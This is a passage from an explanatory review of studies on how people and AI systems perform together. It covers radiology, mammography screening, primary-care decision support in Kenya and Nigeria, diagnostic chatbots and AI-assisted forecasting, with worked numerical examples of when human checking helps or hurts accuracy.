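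The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

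| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If we treat both tasks as two-way choices with independent errors, participants chose the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI about hotel reviews and 86% of those about birds. To beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, they needed 69% and 61%, respectively. These results fit the explanation, but two tasks can't establish a general rule.

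The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The types may differ because people and AI can do separate parts of a creative task, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show that this works.

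These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved language models. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and included 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, but the studies that did this may have differed in other ways too.

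Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence on complementarity than on improvement. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. An agent built on another company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes, but up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors. The new meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by October 2026.

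### Conversation and one-way advice

Some pairings of a person and an AI do outperform both. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. They answered some questions alone and then others while chatting with one of two language models. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, the weaker model (Llama 3.1 8B) 39% and the stronger one (GPT-4o) 71%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that the weaker model raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and the stronger one by 24. With either model, people did better than they or the model did alone.

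Copying can't explain all of the gain, because people also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone. Perhaps a wrong answer with visible working can remind someone of the right method. Some of the gain might also come from people asking the model more than once, since a later attempt could be correct when the first was wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people in an older experiment, where the AI gave a recommendation with an explanation and people couldn't reply. Advice helped when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Risk scores and most diagnostic software also give one-way advice, so the result for conversation may not apply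 to them.

The people who did best with AI were not always those who did best alone. The most precise estimate of the correlation between the two abilities was about 0.64. An institution that chooses reviewers for their unassisted skill may therefore miss some people who would work best with an AI.

### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Giving a person access to a conversational model doesn't guarantee that the two together will beat either alone, or even that the person will do better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which 50 American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without GPT-4, and the difference could easily be chance (95% CI −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 working alone had a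 median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the estimate is imprecise because GPT-4 ran through the cases only three times (95% CI 2 to 30 points).

The physicians may have rejected good answers, or they may never have seen answers as good as the ones the researchers got. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Nine of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before.

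A follow-up trial by Everett and colleagues, using the same cases, supports the second explanation. Physicians pasted each case in full into a version of GPT-4 with prepared instructions, and scored above 80% whether they used it as a first or second opinion. The comparison between the trials isn't randomized, and the model had changed since the first one, but it suggests that better instructions can recover much of the loss. The follow-up does not show complementarity, because the model alone scored slightly higher than the physicians using it.

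The scoring may also exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of 19 points, and most of the rest were for listing the evidence for and against each possibility. A language model can write all this out in seconds, but a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out something obvious.

Few other trials can settle whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In those that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

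### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

Prompting can't be the problem when a person just reads the AI's estimate off a screen. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that various abnormalities were present in chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers compared every estimate with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

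The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates with theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The AI's advice reduced the average gap between their estimates and its own by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they can make use of information that the AI lacks.

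Agarwal and colleagues explain the failure with a model much like the one Rastogi and colleagues used to study anchoring:

$$\text{final odds}=(\text{odds from own reading})^{d}\times(\text{evidence from the AI})^{b}$$

An ideal radiologist has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, *d* is 0.88 but *b* is only 0.26, so AI evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of disease counts as about 1.4 to 1. The researchers call this underweighting "automation neglect", and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports it in a separate experiment.

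Underweighting the AI's advice would by itself reduce the benefit but wouldn't cause harm. A radiologist who moves too little in the right direction changes her decision only when a perfect reasoner would too. The harm comes from treating the AI's estimate as independent of her own when both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts one patient's chance of having the condition at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, she treats the AI's figure as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises her own to about 67%. But the AI has examined the same shadow. If it usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is a sign of disease, its 30% should have lowered her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own leads radiologists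 to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases.

A person can give an adviser too little weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases, so these results need not conflict with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions. Radiologists also varied a lot, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

The five specialists could be wrong, especially about ambiguous images, where the advice seemed to do the most harm. But the results were similar in an analysis of only the cases with a clear verdict and under other standards of accuracy.

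### Giving each case to the person or the AI

Under delegation, the AI decides some or all cases without a person judging each one, so nobody has to combine two opinions or decide who is right when the two disagree. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate in the half of cases where it is confident and 65% accurate in the rest, or 80% overall, while a person is 70% accurate in both halves. If the AI decides the confident half and the person decides the rest, their combined accuracy is 82.5%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

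Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best way to divide X-rays between radiologists and the AI, assuming each radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the X-rays, up to about half, usually without seeing the AI's estimate. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, the most accurate policy would reduce the harm from mistakes and save about $4.90 per case.

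This is a calculation from experimental data, not a trial of the policy. It considers one abnormality at a time, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they received only the cases the AI found difficult. It also assumes they use the AI's advice as they do now. If they could learn to combine it correctly with their own reading, many more cases should go to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

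MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection, tested a more cautious kind of delegation. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's programme. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how, in the trial, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, but it never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her mammogram.

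According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this reduced the reading workload by 44%, which implies that only about one examination in eight had a second reader.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women.

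| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show that they did not rise by more than 20%, and the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than 18%. The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

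That share can rise even if the extra cancers are harmless. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without it. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others might never have caused harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers rather than early "in situ" ones, which is encouraging because in situ cancers are more likely to be harmless.

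MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings without making screening worse. It can't show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of using AI to assign readers from the effect of showing them the AI's findings, so it doesn't contradict the advice to withhold the AI's estimate from radiologists in some cases.

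### When the AI becomes much better than the person

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 or the chest X-ray system in these experiments. To see how this changes the comparison, suppose a person is right 70% of the time and their errors are again independent of the AI's. When they disagree with the AI, they keep their own answer 60% of the time if they are right and 30% of the time if they are wrong, so they can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

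| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 95% |
| Person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Person checks every answer | 81% | 89% |

With the same skill, the person raises the weaker AI's accuracy by one point but lowers the stronger AI's by six. This is because the stronger AI is right in 89% of its disagreements with the person. To improve on it, the person would have to be more than eight times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. With the weaker AI, 1.7 times as likely is enough.

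The accuracy of checked decisions still rises from 81% to 89% with the stronger AI. A study that compared only people with and without AI would report a growing benefit, but would not show that checking had begun to make decisions less accurate than the AI alone.

People may also defer more as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. In the example, if the person stood firm half as often in both cases, accuracy with the stronger AI would rise from 89% to about 92%. Deferring more reduces the damage, but the person's check becomes useful only if they get better at choosing when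 to stand firm.

A check that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst mistakes. In 1,000 cases, the person in the example corrects about 21 of the stronger AI's errors and introduces about 86. The check would still reduce total harm if the errors it corrected were, on average, more than four times as harmful as those it introduced.

A person may also know things that the AI doesn't, as the radiologists with clinical histories did. This advantage shrinks if the institution gives the AI the same information, and newer models can read both notes and images. An advantage that depends on examining the patient or interviewing a family will probably last longer.

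Institutions could also ask people to decide only the cases where the AI is unreliable. Suppose the stronger AI is 60% accurate in the tenth of cases where it is least confident and about 99% accurate in the rest. If a person who is right 70% of the time decides those least-confident cases instead, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The gain disappears if people also find those cases hard and are right only 60% of the time, so an institution would need to measure how well its staff do on the cases it plans to send them.

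## AI advice in working clinics: better records or better results

In most of the medical experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right diagnosis or rating and could score everyone against it. A working clinic has no such answer key, so researchers have to choose what to measure. Some measure process quality, which is how well a clinician carried out the steps of good care, such as asking about symptoms, ordering suitable tests and writing a plan that follows guidelines. Others measure outcomes, which are what the care achieved, such as a correct diagnosis or a recovery.

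Patients can recover after a clinician makes a mistake, or get worse even when the clinician does everything right. For example, a child who is wrongly prescribed an antibiotic for a cold will probably be well in a week.

Process quality is also hard to judge from records, because a reviewer can't tell an examination that never happened from one that nobody wrote down. Suppose clinicians listen to the chests of 80% of coughing children but record the examination for only 50%. If an AI tool prompts them to record it for 70%, a reviewer will see missing examinations fall from 50% to 30%, although the clinicians are examining no more children.

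### Fewer errors on paper in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record while the officer fills it in. The officer sees a green tick if the AI finds no problem, a yellow alert for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one.

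NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table excludes the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool.

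| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that, without the AI, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis, so it was helping to evaluate its own product. The reviewers did not know who had the AI, which gives some protection against bias. But when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. Such random disagreement would normally hide a real improvement rather than create a false one.

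A preference for fuller notes among reviewers is more worrying, because it could make care look better than it was. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, where reviewers depend most on what the clinician wrote down. But fuller notes can't easily explain why the reviewers also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions.

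Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied with getting the drugs they wanted. An AI that prevented needless antibiotic prescriptions might therefore seem to make care worse by this measure.

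### A randomized trial of treatment failure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial designed to measure how patients fared. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or experienced a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which patients' clinicians had used the AI.

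Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the other group (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Public accounts can therefore seem contradictory. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while NPR reports a 23% decrease. Both note that the difference was not statistically significant.

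The raw and adjusted figures probably point in different directions because the two groups saw patients at different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If the AI group saw more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, it could have a higher overall failure rate even if the AI helped at every clinic, as in this invented example:

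| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 102 of 4,500 (2.3%) | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) |

In the real trial, the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Adjusting for individual officers may also have mattered, because it stops a few officers with many patients and unusual failure rates from dominating the result. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the AI's effect, but it is too imprecise to show that the AI had any effect.

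Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The earlier study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If the AI prevents 13% of treatment errors, and those errors are no more dangerous than the rest, it can prevent at most about 13% of the failures that treatment errors cause, which would lower the failure rate from 2% to about 1.75% at best. Detecting a reduction that small would take about 139,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take the same number of patients, though he may have calculated it differently.

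The two Penda studies are therefore compatible. The AI may well have reduced errors as much as the first study suggests, but even then the trial would probably have found no significant effect on patients.

The trial could also have missed some benefits. A baby sent home with an undiagnosed heart defect might seem fine 14 days later. The trial also began only four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics. If officers in the comparison group had used the AI during the first study, they may have kept some of what they learned from it.

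Process quality was again better. The family physicians rated 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the researchers found no significant difference in several specific decisions, including whether officers used antibiotics correctly and whether they diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

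### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of measuring quality on the same patients. At two private clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. The researchers kept both versions.

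A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, so neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Because of an early error in the order of the plans, only the ratings for the last 491 patients count as blinded.

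The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the AI's feedback, and said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 4 percentage points. With the AI, health workers left out slightly fewer medications that patients needed but ordered slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

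The laboratory results were not encouraging either. The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests, and nearly all the tests they skipped would have been negative. But it also led them to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infection. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive, as was one of the 15 extra tests for urinary infection. Health workers were no better at matching treatment to the patients who needed it.

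Academic physicians who never met the patients were much more positive. They reviewed 59 cases, chosen because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The table compares both groups' ratings of these cases.

| | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after AI feedback | −16 points | −4 points |
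| Original plans risking long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after AI feedback | −8 points | −7 points |

Only the academic reviewers found statistically significant changes. They and the on-site physicians estimated almost the same reduction in long-term harm, but the reviewers' estimates were more precise. The two groups disagreed most clearly about errors of any kind, and even there the gap between 16 and 4 points is only borderline significant with so few patients.

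The academic reviewers also saw the on-site physician's notes and the test results, so they weren't simply impressed by better notes. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI often suggested more care. The academic reviewers may have valued the extra care more than the on-site physicians did because they had more training and understood the long-term risks better. Or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep to a demanding treatment.

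The on-site physicians are not a perfect standard either. In the anaemia analysis, about 11% of patients had symptoms and an abnormal blood test, and both the physicians and the health workers failed to order a test for most of them. So advice that moved a plan away from the physician's could occasionally have been right.

### Choosing among the AI's suggestions

The AI in Nigeria suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. By this standard, 53% of suggestions were helpful, 35% were unhelpful and the rest were unclear.

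Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and they were only slightly more likely to follow helpful ones (37%) than unhelpful ones (34%). The gap was wider for prescriptions (52% and 35%) but not for laboratory tests (48% and 45%).

Like most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the health workers used their discretion often but not very well. They ignored most of the advice and were poor at choosing which suggestions to adopt. On average, they adopted 0.74 helpful suggestions and 0.44 unhelpful ones per patient, a net gain of 0.30, compared with 0.66 if they had adopted everything. This calculation counts every suggestion equally, though, and one dangerous prescription could outweigh several useful pieces of advice.

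### Testing for copied reasoning

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked for signs that physicians were adopting an AI's reasoning as their own. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of its three groups, patients spent about three and a half minutes describing their problem to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. PreA then produced a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

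The researchers trained a classifier to tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. If specialists had been copying the reports, the two sets of notes should have differed in recognisable ways. The classifier did no better than chance (p = 0.81), and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly.

This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so that they couldn't paste it into their notes, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Many notes also had blank sections. The test could miss subtler influence too, such as a specialist accepting a wrong diagnosis that looked like an ordinary one. PreA's reports rarely contradicted what the specialists wrote, so the trial may have offered few chances to see whether they would follow bad advice.

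If the notes really were unaffected, PreA probably didn't improve the specialists' diagnoses much either. Yet 65% of the specialists called it useful for their decisions, and most of them valued its diagnostic suggestions. The main measured benefits were in efficiency and patients' experience. Consultations with patients who had used PreA on their own lasted 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and these patients found communication easier. The trial did not measure whether they recovered faster or received more accurate diagnoses.

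### What live use adds to vignettes

A written case includes every fact the clinician and the AI need, but in a clinic somebody has to gather those facts, and an AI that reads only the record can't correct for a question the clinician never asked. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the health workers' descriptions of symptoms with the physicians' and generating the AI's feedback again. Helpful suggestions about prescriptions and tests rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, but unhelpful ones fell only from 0.92 to 0.83.

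Studies of live use can also measure how often clinicians don't use good advice, which trials with planted errors are not designed to do. In the Penda trial, family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate. Clinical officers fully followed 20% and partly followed 57%. The physicians thought the officers' response was justified in 28% of cases.

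An institution can influence how clinicians respond to AI advice. In the first month of Penda's 2025 study, treatment errors were 4% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their handling of red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The reduction grew to 13%, although Penda had also been improving the software during the first month. Pressing clinicians to follow the advice is risky where it is less reliable. In Nigeria, pushing health workers to accept more suggestions about laboratory tests would have moved their plans further from the physicians' plans.

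Other studies of AI advice in primary care show a similar gap between process and outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies published by the end of 2025. Some found improvements in detection or care. For instance, an AI that reads heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. But only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit.

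*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) also found more consistent gains in workflow than in patients' health. It notes that older decision-support software had the same problem. None of the 11 studies reviewed measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. When such a study finds no benefit, readers can't tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians ignored it.

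Researchers could make outcome trials more practical by enrolling patients who are more likely to get worse. If treatment failed for 10% of patients instead of 2%, detecting the same one-eighth reduction in failures would take about 26,000 patients rather than 139,000. The result might not apply to patients with coughs and colds, who take up most of a clinic's day but have the least to gain from better advice.

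## Shared advice and the accuracy of groups

Many institutions combine several people's judgements, as when a parole board votes, a hiring panel averages its ratings, or a forecasting team reports its median estimate. Shared AI advice can make every member of such a group more accurate and still make the group less accurate, because the members start to make the same mistakes.

Groups can beat individuals because their members' errors partly cancel out. If one forecaster is 10 points too high and another is 6 points too low, their average is only 2 points too high. Correlated errors, which several judges make on the same cases, don't cancel. Suppose *n* judges are unbiased, each has an error variance of *s*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The error variance of their average is

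$$s^{2}\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. With 20 judges, raising the correlation *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the variance from 0.145*s*² to 0.525*s*². If each judge's typical error is 10 points, the group's typical error rises from 3.8 to 7.2 points. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges could reduce it below about 7.1 points.

### When better members make a worse group

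Shared advice raises *r*, because everyone moves towards the same number, but good advice also lowers *s*². Suppose 20 forecasters have typical errors of 10 points, with a correlation of 0.1, and each gives a weight of 0.5 to the same AI, whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

| | AI's typical error | Each forecaster's typical error | Correlation between forecasters | Typical error of the average |
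|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 10 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| More accurate AI | 5 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Less accurate AI | 8 | 6.4 | 0.45 | 4.4 |

Both AIs are more accurate than any of the forecasters, and both make every forecaster more accurate, but the less accurate AI makes the group less accurate. At this weight, advice helps individuals if the AI's typical error is below about 17 points, but it helps the group only if that error is below about 6.6 points.

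Forecasters can cause this problem by weighting the advice to minimize their own errors. For the less accurate AI, that weight is about 0.61, which would raise the group's typical error to 5.1 points. The best weight for the group is about 0.18, which would reduce its typical error to 3.4 points. An organization could therefore collect everyone's forecast before showing them any advice, as commit-first designs do, and then include the AI's estimate when it averages the forecasts.

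### A good adviser and a deliberately poor one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how AI advice affects individual forecasters and the crowd. In November 2023, 991 online participants answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December.

One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A second group could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that the researchers had told not to make forecasts.

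The table expresses errors as multiples of the standard deviation of the control group's errors, so lower is better. It also shows the results when one question is excluded, which asked about bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power.

| | Control | Good adviser | Poor adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average individual error, without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
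| Error of the median forecast, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the median forecast, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the good adviser reduced individual errors by 24% and the poor adviser by 28%, a difference that was not significant. Without the bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the good adviser was significantly better. The researchers had not planned to drop that question, but its median forecast was about 100,000 times higher in the poor adviser's group than in the other groups. This may be because some people in the other groups confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin.

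The results for the crowd depend even more on this question. When it is included, the poor adviser's group had the most accurate median forecast. Without it, the poor adviser still made individuals more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast had nearly twice the error. We would expect this pattern if the advice pulled many people in the same wrong direction. Schoenegger and colleagues consider the evidence on crowds inconclusive, which is reasonable because dropping one of the six questions reverses the result.

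### Why poor advice helped

When the researchers gave the poor adviser only the text of each question, its forecasts were 13% to 471% too high. The good adviser's forecasts were off by 4% to 55%. Surprisingly, people improved about as much with either adviser.

One likely reason is that many participants didn't know even roughly how large the numbers should be. Suppose the true figure is 100,000 and someone guesses 5,000. Advice of 146,000 is 46% too high, but moving halfway towards it gives 75,500, which cuts the error by about three-quarters. The same advice would make an expert's guess of 95,000 less accurate. It could also make a crowd's average less accurate if its members' wild guesses had been cancelling out.

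Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think more carefully. Comparison with the control group can't test this, because the control chatbot was weaker and also did not forecast. A better test would give people a strong model that discusses each question but never gives a number. If they improved as much with that model, the discussion would explain the gain.

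The experiment also had no group that made forecasts without AI. If talking to a weak chatbot distracted people, the gains of 24% and 28% would overstate how much the advisers helped compared with unassisted forecasting.

### A newer trial of assisted forecasters

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study in which 77 people in teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, and then made individual forecasts. Some teams could use one of four language models, and the others worked without AI. Ming later sorted the people in the AI teams by how they had used the model.

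The table gives Brier scores, the mean squared error of the probabilities, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 25.

| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Average of the four models alone | – | 5.5 |
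| Market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess would have done better by always answering 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their reasoning instead of challenging it.

The people who reasoned back and forth did very well, but there were only nine of them. Because teammates discussed the questions, those nine may amount to a few independent results. They also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so telling other people to work the same way might not help as much.

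Businesses face a similar question when they let staff adjust automated sales forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail experiment in which automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human input helped over long periods in stable conditions. The paper also describes a bakery where AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

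### Averaging people and models

An organization can also combine human and machine judgements without revising either. Schoenegger and other researchers tried this in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), giving 12 language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament with 925 human forecasters. The models' combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the human crowd's, though 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

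In a second study, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, so that people were advising the models. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The models had both forecasts, so they must have combined them badly, much as radiologists did with an AI's estimates.

Mixed groups have done well in other tasks too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixtures of people and language models beat groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate, but the people's answers were more diverse. In medicine, Zöller and colleagues (2025), whom Ming cites, reached a similar conclusion in *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical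 vignettes*.

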